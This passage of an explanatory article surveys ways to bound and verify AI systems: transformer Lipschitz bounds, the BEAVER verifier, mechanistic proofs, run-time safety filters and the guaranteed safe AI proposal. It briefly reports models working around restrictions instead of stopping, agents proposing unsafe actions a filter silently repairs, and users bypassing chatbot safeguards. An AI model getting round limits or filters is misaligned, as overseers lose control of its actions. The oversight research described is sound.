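The slope of attention is unbounded because attention multiplies its inputs by one another. The softmax, which turns these products into weights, does not cause this. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) shows that the softmax's output changes by at most half as much as its input, and reports measured ratios as high as 0.4999 in the language model GPT-2.

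The comparison lemma needs only a local Lipschitz condition, which attention meets. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that a real transformer has finitely many possible input texts, so its inputs are bounded. For inputs within a fixed radius, *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves that the Lipschitz constant grows no faster than the square root of the number of tokens. Going from a hundred tokens to a million therefore multiplies this bound by a hundred. Kim and colleagues also designed an attention layer that compares tokens by distance instead of multiplying them. Its Lipschitz constant is finite for every text length, even when the inputs are unbounded.

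The constant exists, so the remaining question is how large it is. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 145 million parameters while limiting how much each weight matrix could magnify its input. They removed the layers that normally rescale a transformer's internal values, because those layers have no useful Lipschitz constant, and changed the attention formula to make it less sensitive. The table gives the share of tokens in unseen internet text that each model predicted correctly.

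| Largest magnification per weight matrix | Lipschitz bound | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% |
| No limit (ordinary training) | none | 39.4% |

The third model also needed four times as much training text as the ordinary one. A much smaller transformer, with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2, did well on Shakespeare's works, so a low bound doesn't always make a model perform poorly. On internet text, the bound of 10^264 is too large to give a useful bracket.

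That number is an upper bound, and the true sensitivity may be far lower. Newhouse and colleagues bound each component separately and then combine the bounds across layers. Suppose one layer multiplies a first variable by 10 and a second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together the layers leave both variables unchanged, but the product of their separate bounds is 100. A stack of 132 such pairs would have a computed bound of 10^264 and a true sensitivity of 1. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value was 160 in the 10^264 model and 148,480 in the ordinary one, which suggests that the 10^264 model runs far from its worst case. The bound also grows quickly with depth, because each attention layer's bound depends on the maximum possible size of its inputs, and that maximum grows through the layers below.

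Even a small constant for the network would not guarantee a small constant for the agent. If the program always picks the most probable token, and "keep" and "delete" are almost equally probable, an arbitrarily small change in their probabilities can switch the command it runs, even though the probabilities change smoothly.

### What could be ordered

The Kamke condition requires an order, so it cannot be applied to text. In the heated room, more heat meant a higher temperature, but text has no comparable order. The numbers a vocabulary assigns to its tokens are arbitrary, and adding a word does not change the reply in a consistent direction. For example, adding "not" reverses an instruction, and adding another "not" can restore it.

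Texts can be ordered by placing each one below all its continuations. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use this order to define harm so that once part of a reply is harmful, no later words can make the reply harmless. The harmful replies then form an increasing set, as in stochastic dominance. But this order ranks a text only against its own continuations. The model also doesn't preserve the order, because a longer prompt can make harm either more or less likely. Many properties other than harm don't persist as text is added. For example, adding a closing bracket can make an invalid computer program valid.

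The resources an agent uses are easier to bound. Money spent and tool calls made can only rise, so if each step adds at most a known amount, two simple counters bound the total from below and above. These bounds come from limits on the agent's actions, which the next section discusses, and require no knowledge of the model. A score from a program that monitors the agent is harder to bound because doing so requires knowing how the score depends on the text, which raises the sensitivity problem again.

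The most useful choice so far is the probability of an event. Let V(s) be the probability that a partial reply s ends up with some property, such as containing no private data. Then

V(s) = Σ p(t | s) · V(s followed by t)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens t. This is the monotone update from the interval Markov chains, so it requires no order on the texts themselves.

### The state of an agent that keeps notes

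The state of a plain language model is the text currently in its context window. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^160 possible replies of 32 tokens. A box encloses these replies poorly because almost every point in a box around the numbers for "keep" and "delete" represents no token.

Tools and memory enlarge the state. When the text exceeds the model's context limit, the program may drop the oldest tokens, but an agent that saved them in a file can read them again, so the file is part of the state. If the agent can run code, the computer's memory is also part of the state. Web pages and people's replies act as disturbances, and nobody can usefully list their possible values.

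Uncertainty also compounds on long tasks, as it did in the interval models. If a verifier leaves 1 per cent of the probability unresolved at every step, up to 63 per cent can be unresolved after 100 steps.

### What Rice's theorem forbids

People sometimes argue that nobody can verify such agents even in principle, citing a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function the program computes has a given property, unless all such functions have the property or none do. To see why, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever returns "yes". Take any program P, and write a second program that runs P, ignores the result and returns "yes". The second program returns "yes" exactly when P finishes, so the checker could be used to decide whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936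 that no algorithm can do that.

The theorem concerns a single method that must always give the right answer for every program, including programs with unlimited memory. It still allows a proof about one particular program, and it allows a sound method that sometimes returns "don't know", as happens when an outer bound overlaps the forbidden region. It also doesn't apply to finite systems. A language model with a length limit has finitely many replies, so a computer could list them all and add up the probabilities of the bad ones. Even without that limit, a model that reads only its last million tokens is a Markov chain with finitely many states, so an algorithm can in principle compute the probability that it ever writes a given sentence.

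Verification becomes undecidable again if the agent's tools can run any program without a limit on time and memory. The property being checked can also make it undecidable. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) note in *BEAVER* that deciding whether code is secure is undecidable in general. They therefore use a fixed checking program that always gives an answer, and their guarantees cover that program's verdicts rather than security itself. For a model with short replies, the practical obstacle is the number of cases, 10^160, rather than Rice's theorem.

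### Sound bounds on a reply

BEAVER, the verifier that Wadhwa and colleagues built, avoids most of those cases because a few replies usually account for most of the probability. It starts with one prompt and the bounds 0 and 1 on the probability of an acceptable reply. At each step it takes the most probable unresolved text. If that text is a complete reply, BEAVER runs the checking program on it; otherwise it runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. Suppose it has found acceptable replies with a total probability of 0.70 and unacceptable ones with 0.15. The remaining 0.15 is unresolved, so the true probability is between 0.70 and 0.85. In the update for V, this amounts to giving every unresolved text the value 0 for the lower bound and 1 for the upper.

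No verifier of this kind can resolve every text more probable than a given ε with fewer runs of the model than BEAVER. A text is never more probable than its beginning, so every such verifier must expand all unfinished texts more probable than ε, and BEAVER expands only those.

The tests covered five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and used 300 prompts per task. One task checked C and C++ code completions for known security flaws, and another checked text continuations for toxic language. Replies in both were at most 32 tokens long. A prompt counts as "risky" if BEAVER proves that the chance of an acceptable reply is below 90 per cent, "safe" if it proves that the chance is at least 90 per cent, and "open" if it proves neither.

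| Model | Code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: average bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 | 0.684 to 0.908 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 | 0.031 to 0.317 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 | 0.004 to 0.394 |
| Qwen3-30B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 | 0.566 to 0.786 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 | 0.022 to 0.237 |

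The prompts combine difficult requests with instructions designed to provoke failures, so these figures do not describe ordinary use. Model size is no barrier, though, since the average gap for toxicity is 0.22 for both the smallest model and the largest. BEAVER runs the network on actual texts and never has to bound it over a box, so a larger network only makes each run slower. A prompt took about two minutes.

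The guarantee is still narrow. Even a "safe" prompt may produce an unacceptable reply one time in ten. The verifier needs the model's exact probabilities, which companies rarely release in full, and the bounds hold only when the program draws tokens using those probabilities unadjusted. The verifier left between 40 and 54 per cent of the code prompts undecided. It also has to expand more texts as replies get longer, and agents write far more than 32 tokens.

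The problem arises in models that reason at length before they answer. Wadhwa and colleagues could not enclose all the possible reasoning, so they sampled 50 reasoning texts for each of ten prompts per task and bounded only the answers that followed. On the code task, they examined cases where the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check. In 22 per cent of these cases for one model and 49 per cent for another, they proved that the final answer had more than a 10 per cent chance of failing the same check, which reading the reasoning would not have revealed.

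A smaller study shows how the gap depends on training. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) turned a model's possible outputs into a Markov chain, leaving out tokens with a probability below 0.5 per cent and counting what they left out as unresolved. Their first model was a four-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 53 tokens that plans how to manufacture a part. After training on 70 per cent of the data, its average probability of producing a well-formed plan was between 0.974 and 1. After training on 1 per cent, the bounds were 0.128 and 0.991, because the model spread its probability over very many plans. The bounds are therefore wider for a model that spreads its probability over many outputs than for one that concentrates it on a few, whether or not those outputs are correct.

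The second model, with 87 million parameters, writes chemical formulas as text. Building a chain of at most 20 tokens took eight minutes per prompt on average. For 110 of 200 prompts, Spieker and colleagues found no output that described a possible molecule. The model might still be able to write one for those prompts, because the chain leaves out the rarer outputs.

Nazeri and colleagues compute only a lower bound on the probability of harmful replies. They look inside the model for a direction associated with harmful replies and search the texts that point that way. The bound is the sum of the probabilities of the harmful replies they find, so it holds even if the direction is wrong. In tests on Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4, with replies of up to 128 tokens, the lower bounds never exceeded 1.4 in a million. Because the search may miss harmful replies, a lower bound can prove that harm is possible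 but not that it is rare.

Upper bounds are harder to establish than lower bounds because they must account for everything the search has missed. The same imbalance appears in estimates of the risk that a model repeats its training text almost word for word. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the upper bound from its basic search as often too loose to be useful.

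### Statistical certificates

If 300 independent replies to a prompt contain no failure, the standard Clopper–Pearson interval puts the failure probability below 1.2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Unlike a sound bound, this method gives a wrong interval in up to 5 per cent of uses, and it is impossible to tell from the interval alone whether it is wrong. However, the method needs no access to the model's probabilities and works for replies of any length.

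The two kinds of bound can be far apart. In tests by Nazeri and colleagues, sampling with the same budget of about a thousand tokens gave a lower limit of zero and upper limits between 4 and 28 per cent. The sound lower bounds were around a millionth or much less, so the true probability could lie anywhere in a range spanning several orders of magnitude. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) offers an efficient way to estimate such small probabilities, but an estimate may be too high or too low.

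Wadhwa and colleagues combine the two kinds. They drew 300 prompts at random from a large collection of hostile prompts and computed a sound bound for each. In a third task, which tested whether models leak email addresses, they concluded with 95 per cent confidence that at least 42 per cent of the collection was risky for every model. The only uncertainty comes from the random choice of prompts. The conclusion covers only that collection, however, and an agent's own actions keep changing the texts it reads.

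### Proofs from a model's mechanism

All these methods use only the probabilities that the network returns. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to use the network's inner workings instead. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. By examining the weights, they found that the attention on a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each unit increase in the number, and that the model then copies whichever number it attends to most.

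A proof can run the model on all 16.8 million inputs, or it can use this mechanism to check fewer cases. For example, Gross and colleagues show that if the model is right on certain related inputs that each contain at most three different numbers, it must be right on the original input.

| Proof | Accuracy proved, on average | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
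| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the full explanation of the mechanism | 70.2% | 2 million |

The second proof takes four million times less compute than the first and loses less than five points. Moving from the second to the third saves much less compute and loses another 25 points. The model's tokens are numbers, so they have an order that ordinary text lacks. The proof relies on this order. Because attention rises with the size of the number, the proof can use one worst case for all sufficiently small numbers.

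The bounds loosen because the proof must assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out, separately for each part. When Gross and colleagues simplified four weight matrices one by one, each error was small, but the worst-case combination of the errors was so large that the resulting bound was vacuous. Interval propagation has the same problem when it treats two neurons as if they could receive different values of the same input.

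Later work ran into the same limit. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the approach to 100 networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. The proofs guaranteed an accuracy near 100 per cent for about half of the networks but only 0 per cent for the rest, whose workings the explanation did not capture. In the AXRP podcast episode *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross recalled that the project began as a way to get proofs and became a way to measure understanding, because proofs are so hard to get.

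Writing a proof by hand for each model is slow, so *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to automate the work. A second network, called a crosscoder, describes the activity in all of a model's layers as a combination of simpler features. If the description of one layer is off by at most ε, the description of the next is off by at most

K·ε + (the new error in that layer)

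where K is the layer's Lipschitz constant. For a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, this gave informative bounds within a single layer of one type, but none for the whole model. Other projects also certify parts: *BlockCert* (2025) issues certificates for single blocks of a transformer, and *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automatic solvers to check small circuits on a stated set of inputs. Joining such certificates into a guarantee for a whole model would again require limits on how much each part magnifies the errors of the one before.

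## What can be guaranteed if the agent may take any permitted action?

The two stuck heaters bounded the room's temperature without using any information about the agent's network, so the same approach works for a language model or an agent that nobody has built yet. We write the environment as x' = f(x, u), let the action u take any value in the permitted set U, and treat u as we treated the disturbance w. If U is a box, the embedding system needs only its lowest and highest corners, and one run encloses every state that any agent could reach by taking permitted actions.

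This bound does not depend on the agent's ability. A more capable agent chooses better among the permitted actions, so it may reach states that a less capable one would never find, but the bound already covers those states. The same is true of bounds based on simple counters. If an agent can make at most 20 payments a day and the bank rejects any payment above 50 euros, the agent can spend at most 1,000 euros a day.

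### Why a fixed limit is rarely enough

Sometimes a permanent limit on the actions solves the problem. If the heated room starts below 19 degrees and stores medicine that spoils above that temperature, limiting the heater to 4.5 degrees per hour keeps the medicine safe forever, and the owner gives up only a tenth of the heater's power.

Suppose a car is 100 metres from a wall, travels towards it at 10 m/s and can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². An unknown driver could hit the wall after 6.2 seconds, so the bracket guarantees safety only until then. Forbidding acceleration extends the guarantee to only 10 seconds. A permanent limit could keep the car safe forever only by preventing it from driving at all.

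Holding a steady speed is harmless 100 metres from the wall but disastrous at 5 metres, so the set of permitted actions has to depend on the state if the driver is to do useful work.

### Run-time assurance

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to do this with a *run-time assurance* system, which sits between a machine and its untrusted *primary controller*, such as a learned agent. The system lets safe actions through and replaces or modifies the others, often by handing control to a simple, verified *backup controller*. The safety filters described earlier are run-time assurance systems, and engineers often call all such systems safety filters.

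One of these systems saved a student F-16 pilot in May 2016. The pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The filter detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It needed the aircraft's state and a recovery manoeuvre, but no model of the pilot.

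A filter has to keep the system in states from which the backup can avoid the forbidden ones forever. These are only some of the states that aren't forbidden. A car one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 10 m/s hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver can prevent the crash. To do this, the backup needs a safe state or motion that it can maintain indefinitely, such as being stopped for a car. Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling for fixed-wing aircraft and certain orbits for spacecraft.

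### The car and the wall

Suppose the filter checks the car every 0.5 seconds, and the backup brakes at 5 m/s². The car's position and speed form a monotone system with acceleration as the input, so full acceleration is the worst thing the driver can do before the next check. Starting at 10 m/s, the car then covers

10 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 5.25 metres

and reaches 11 m/s. Braking to a stop from that speed takes

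11² / (2 × 5) = 12.1 metres

If more than 17.35 metres remain, the driver may therefore act freely until the next check. The filter then repeats the calculation with the new speed and distance. If the car fails this test, the filter brakes. Because the car passed the previous test, braking now will still stop it in time. The guarantee therefore has no time limit, although each calculation covers only the next few seconds.

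The required distance grows quickly with speed.

| Speed at the check | Distance before the next check | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.75 m | 3.6 m | 6.35 m |
| 10 m/s | 5.25 m | 12.1 m | 17.35 m |
| 20 m/s | 10.25 m | 44.1 m | 54.35 m |

At 10 m/s, even immediate braking takes 10 metres. The other 7.35 metres are needed because the filter doesn't know what the driver will do for the next half second. Checking every 0.1 seconds reduces the total to 11.41 metres. Inspecting the driver's command also helps. If the command is to hold a steady speed for the next half second, and the filter makes sure that the car does so, 15 metres is enough.

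### Predicting the backup with an embedding system

For the car, we could calculate the worst case by hand. For a machine with several interacting variables and unknown disturbances, the filter has to enclose the reachable set, and it has to do so before the next action is due. Mixed-monotone embeddings are well suited to this because they need only one simulation. Abate, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions*, use them as follows:

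1. Before operation begins, the designer finds a small safe set in which the backup can hold the system forever, whatever the permitted disturbances do.
2. At each update, the filter encloses the states that the system could reach if it carried out the proposed command for a short time.
3. Starting from that box, the filter runs the embedding system for the machine under the *backup* controller.
4. If no box along the way touches the forbidden region and the last box lies inside the small safe set, the command goes through. Otherwise the backup acts.

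The learned agent appears only in step 2, through its proposed command, so the designer doesn't have to bound its network or find a decomposition function for a loop that contains it. The decomposition function describes the backup's loop, and the designer can choose a backup that makes this function easy to find. Wrapping can still widen the boxes, but a box that is too wide only makes the filter override the agent earlier than necessary.

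Abate and colleagues tested the method on a platform that floats on air bearings and turns with gas thrusters, like a spacecraft. Its state has five variables, two for the direction it points and three for its rotation. A person with a joystick tried to point the platform's laser into a ring about 18 feet away, while the filter had to keep the laser at least 5 degrees away from the ring's direction. Ten times a second, the filter predicted 0.6 seconds of the person's command followed by 15 seconds of the backup. It computed 156 boxes, one for every tenth of a second, in about one millisecond. The laser never came within 5 degrees of the ring's direction. In one override, the filter predicted that the backup would return the platform to the small safe set within 11 seconds.

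A learned agent could replace the person without any change to the filter. But the proof has two gaps. First, boxes a tenth of a second apart don't cover the moments in between, which Hobbs and colleagues address with finer steps or a safety margin. Second, the prediction assumes that the backup takes over after 0.6 seconds, while the filter may hand over control after 0.1 seconds. An earlier handover is probably safer, but the calculation doesn't prove it. In the car example, the two handover times are the same.

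### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

A filter that switches to full braking at 17.35 metres gives a rough ride. A *control barrier function* allows gentler corrections. It measures the safety margin h, which for the car is the remaining distance minus the braking distance:

h = s − v²/10

The filter then picks the action closest to the agent's own for which

h' ≥ −c·h

where c is a positive constant. By the comparison lemma, h(t) is at least h(0)·e^(−ct), so a positive margin can shrink but never reaches zero. With c = 1 and a speed of 10 m/s, the driver may hold a steady speed at 20 metres but may not accelerate. At 15 metres the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder, and at 10 metres it must brake at the full 5.

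In *Enforcing Safety at Runtime for Systems with Disturbances*, Abate and Coogan (2020) combined this idea with embedding systems. Their margin measures how far the backup's predicted box lies inside the small safe set at the moment in the look-ahead when it is deepest inside. They simulated three vehicles that had to stay within a set distance of their neighbours. Each decision took 0.54 seconds on average, but the simulation needed one every 0.01 seconds, so this version was much too slow for a real vehicle.

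*Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, by Llanes, Abate and Coogan, shows that the filter can run fast enough to use on drones in flight. An unsafe controller ordered two 700-gram drones to the same point, and the filter kept them apart. A small computer on each drone took under five milliseconds to enclose the reachable set in a box and under one more to choose an action, and it repeated this 100 times a second. The main obstacle to larger systems is that the filter evaluates the margin at every corner of the box. The number of corners doubles with each state variable, rising from 256 for the pair's eight variables to over a million for twenty.

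### Overriding too often

These filters check whether the backup could rescue the system, so they may override an agent that has a different safe plan. Suppose the car is 14 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, and its driver is about to take a turn-off 8 metres ahead. After another half second at this speed, the car would be 9 metres from the wall and need 10 metres to stop, so the filter brakes, even though the driver would have turned in time.

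*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that differ on this point. *Model predictive shielding* checks a single plan, in which the agent acts until the next update and the backup then takes over. *Gatekeeper* also checks later handovers and looks for the latest safe one. If the handover comes after one second, the car has already turned and can brake on the clear side road, so gatekeeper lets the driver continue. The paper proves that gatekeeper lets the agent act in every state where model predictive shielding does.

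This freedom depends on predicting the agent. Half a second into the plan, the car can no longer stop before the wall, so it is safe only if it turns as planned. The filter could store the checked commands and carry them out itself. If it instead lets the agent choose again, the guarantee no longer covers an arbitrary agent.

### Filters that are themselves learned

For systems with many variables, it may be impractical to compute the safe set or design a backup by hand, so researchers now train networks to supply both. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), one network evaluates whether a robot's proposed action is safe, and the filter searches for the nearest action that the network rates as safe. If it finds none, a learned fallback policy acts. The robot trains with the same filter it will use when deployed, so it learns strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides.

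*FAITH* (2026) reports that an agent trained through a finished learned filter was safe 100 per cent of the time in one test. Safety depended heavily on the filter's training data. When those data came from the filtered agent instead of the backup, safety was 97.66 per cent in that test and 83.87 per cent in another, where results varied widely.

These are test results, so they don't establish soundness. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that a neural filter greatly reduced violations during training, but acknowledges that such filters lack formal guarantees. Hobbs and colleagues cite a civil aviation standard of about one failure in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. A learned filter also moves the problem of guaranteeing a network's behaviour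 from the agent's network to the filter's.

A perfect safety record may also be weak evidence that the agent behind the filter is safe. *Who Earns the Safety?* (2026) points out that an agent can keep proposing unsafe actions while the filter repairs them all, so the combined system records no violations. The guarantee still holds if the filter is sound, but the unsafe proposals matter when someone removes the filter or one of its assumptions fails. Counting the filter's overrides would reveal the problem in advance.

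### Which assumptions hold for software agents?

The guarantee for an arbitrary agent rests on four assumptions: the list of actions is complete, the limits on them hold physically, the backup works, and we can write the harm as a set of states. All four are plausible for the car, because the driver has only a few controls, the engine and brakes have measurable limits, a stopped car stays stopped, and a collision can be defined by position. Each can still fail. On a 5 per cent downhill slope, gravity adds about 0.5 m/s² to the acceleration and reduces the braking by the same amount, which raises the required distance from 17.35 to about 19.4 metres. The drones' guarantee depended on horizontal disturbances of at most 0.0000005 m/s², which a light breeze would exceed, so that flight is better evidence of the filter's speed than of its soundness.

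For a software agent with web access, the list of actions is the hardest of the four to complete. Describing its actions as "send any text to any address" leaves out the effects of the text, which may place an order, start a program on another computer or persuade a person to do something. A useful bracket would have to include all these effects. The list is much easier to complete if the agent can only read saved copies of web pages and call a few fixed tools.

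Software limits are only as reliable as the software that enforces them. A bank's 50-euro spending limit can be almost as firm as a limit on an engine if the agent can't change the bank's settings or open another account. An instruction in the agent's prompt not to spend more is not a limit in this sense. In most of the cases described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which is evidence that an assumed limit may not hold.

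The obvious backup is to stop the agent, which prevents further actions but doesn't recall an email or end a program the agent has started elsewhere. Stopping halfway through a database change may leave the data in a worse state than finishing would. A backup works better if actions stay reversible for a while, such as when a bank holds each payment for an hour. The hour corresponds to the car's stopping distance, and the filter must detect a problem and cancel the payment within that time.

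Some harms, such as a balance below zero or a missing file, are easy to define as sets of states. Misleading a customer is harder to define this way because it depends on what the customer knew and understood. A designer would have to settle for the output of a checking program, as BEAVER does.

All four assumptions can hold for a narrow part of what a software agent does. Suppose its budget is 1,000 euros, the bank enforces the 50-euro limit on each payment, and a filter outside the agent's control checks the total after every ten payments. The agent could spend 500 euros between checks, so it may act freely only while at least 500 euros remain. If the filter checks before every payment, only 50 euros need to remain. No agent can overspend under either rule, but the filter can't check whether the purchases were useful to the owner.

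## Does a bracket computed on a model hold in the world?

Every bound so far is a theorem about a model, and it protects people only if the model is right about the things the proof uses. For example, the agent with the 1,000-euro budget cannot overspend if the bank enforces its limit, and the heated room stays inside its bracket if it loses heat at the rate in the equation.

### Model error as a disturbance

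Engineers usually handle an imperfect model by treating its error as one more disturbance. If the true rate of change never differs from the model's by more than ε, the real system is the model plus a disturbance between −ε and ε. A bracket that allows for every such disturbance therefore encloses the real runs.

Suppose the room's heat-loss coefficient, 0.5 in the model, is really somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Between 10 and 20 degrees, this difference changes the room's rate of heating or cooling by at most 1 degree per hour. The bracket we already computed for a disturbance of that size shows that a room starting at 15 degrees will be between 10.58 and 19.42 degrees after two hours, whatever the agent does. This bracket is wider than necessary because it allows an error of a full degree per hour even at 11 degrees, where the true error is at most 0.1. Using the two extreme coefficients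 directly gives a narrower bracket of 11.51 to 19.13 degrees.

The error limit has also been established only for temperatures between 10 and 20 degrees. For about two and a half hours, the bracket stays in that range, and so does the room. After that, the calculation relies on an error limit that nobody has established.

If the limit is wrong, the proof contains no mistake but one of its premises is false. Suppose sunshine adds 2 degrees per hour beyond the limit. The room can then reach 21.95 degrees after two hours, against a supposed maximum of 19.42. How much damage this does depends on the loop. The room loses heat faster as it warms, so the excess can never be more than 4 degrees. For systems that act in steps, Galarza-Jimenez, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Trajectory-Based Safety of Monotone Systems*, give a general formula. If two runs start together and their disturbances never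 differ by more than D, then after t steps they are at most

L_w · D · (1 + L_x + L_x² + … + L_x^(t−1))

apart, where L_x and L_w are the Lipschitz constants for the state and the disturbance. With L_w = 1 and D = 0.1, the runs stay within 1 of each other forever if L_x is 0.9. If L_x is 1.1, they may be 116 apart after 50 steps.

A monitor can catch some of these errors. If the thermometer reads 20 degrees after two hours, the model is wrong and a backup should take over. A reading of 17 doesn't confirm the model, since the error may show up only later.

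### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying guarantees of this kind to very capable AI. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it fails, relative to the world model. For the room that stores medicine, the world model is the heat-loss equation with its disturbances, the specification is "below 19 degrees", and the comparison systems serve as the verifier.

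The world model, like a bracket, can be sound without being exact. It must cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the range of what could happen.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests cannot replace such guarantees. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A self-driving car's million safe miles may be poor evidence of its future safety if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later helped cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. Engineers have well-tested equations for loads and steel, but the proposal would require equations for how people respond to an AI system's advice, which nobody has.

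### Objections and replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, likes formal verification but argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that its advocates overstate what it can do. Even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools. A proof that treats the computer's rounded arithmetic as exact would not apply to the program that runs.

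Researchers behind the proposal reply that nobody needs to verify the weights. The AI would have to supply a proof with each solution, and a small trusted program, which they call a gatekeeper, would check the proof before the solution could take effect. Checking a proof takes little computation even when finding it is hard. Like a run-time filter, this check works however the AI arrived at its answer. It solves the problem with the weights, but the proof is still about a model of what the solution will do.

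A more serious objection, from Hatfield-Dodds, is that a proof relative to a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality, and might do better to analyse the threats directly. Andrew Dickson adds that proofs apply to symbols, while chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Nor can anyone measure a physical system's starting state precisely enough for an exact prediction. Much of the argument has been about a suggestion that DNA-synthesis machines should prove each sequence safe for humans before making it. Hatfield-Dodds likens this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

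The published reply is that a guarantee needs a sound model, not a complete one, and that the starting state can be a range, as it is in a bracket. For example, to show that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Another reply avoids the biology by having a biosafety board approve a list of sequences, so the proof only has to show that the machine makes nothing else.

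Both replies work because they prove a weaker claim. With the list, the board may still approve something dangerous. The protein comparison assumes that a sequence is harmless if it cannot enter human cells in this way, so it misses a gene for a toxin. Similarly, a programmer can prove that a program never overruns its own memory, but needs a model of someone else's database to prove that the program never triggers an unknown bug in it.

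Some advocates would use AI mainly as a tool for producing verified software. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such software can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Also, anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take and carrying out the answers. Advocates reply that people can keep using machine learning, and that provable checks should protect the equipment a rogue agent would need, such as computer hardware and DNA-synthesis machines. These checks would limit what an unverified agent can do through the protected equipment, but not what it can do by other means.

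Dickson also expected AI to become useful for building formal models only when it was too late. Advocates pointed to AI's rapid progress in proving theorems, and they were right about that, but proving theorems faster doesn't make the model more accurate. The advocates concede that their approach doesn't suit chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended conversation, and they recommend it for power grids, supply chains and software. Critics find this exasperating, since the advocates call the work urgent because of general AI but defend its feasibility with examples from well-understood domains. Advocates reply that many narrow guarantees for critical infrastructure would still reduce the harm a dangerous AI could do.

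### How ARIA's programme changed course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this line of research with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. Its plan in early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

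By November 2025, AI had improved faster than the plan assumed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that there was little point in funding a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, since ordinary leading models would soon have many of the same abilities. ARIA cancelled that part and put its £18 million into software tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. When a model is openly available, a gatekeeper around one copy does not constrain the others.

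Nora Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple, writes in the revised thesis *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help to prove real software and hardware correct, including code that runs on millions of Android devices and systems for containing AI agents. An earlier American programme showed on a small scale that verified components can withstand sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter.

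These reasons concern the speed of AI progress and the politics around it, so the change of course doesn't show that the critics were right about world models. But it does move the programme to where models are most accurate, because a program's code largely determines what the program will do, whereas any equation for a power grid is an approximation. Ammann still intends to move on to energy and transport as the tools mature. As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must check carefully.

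### The most cautious plausible hypothesis

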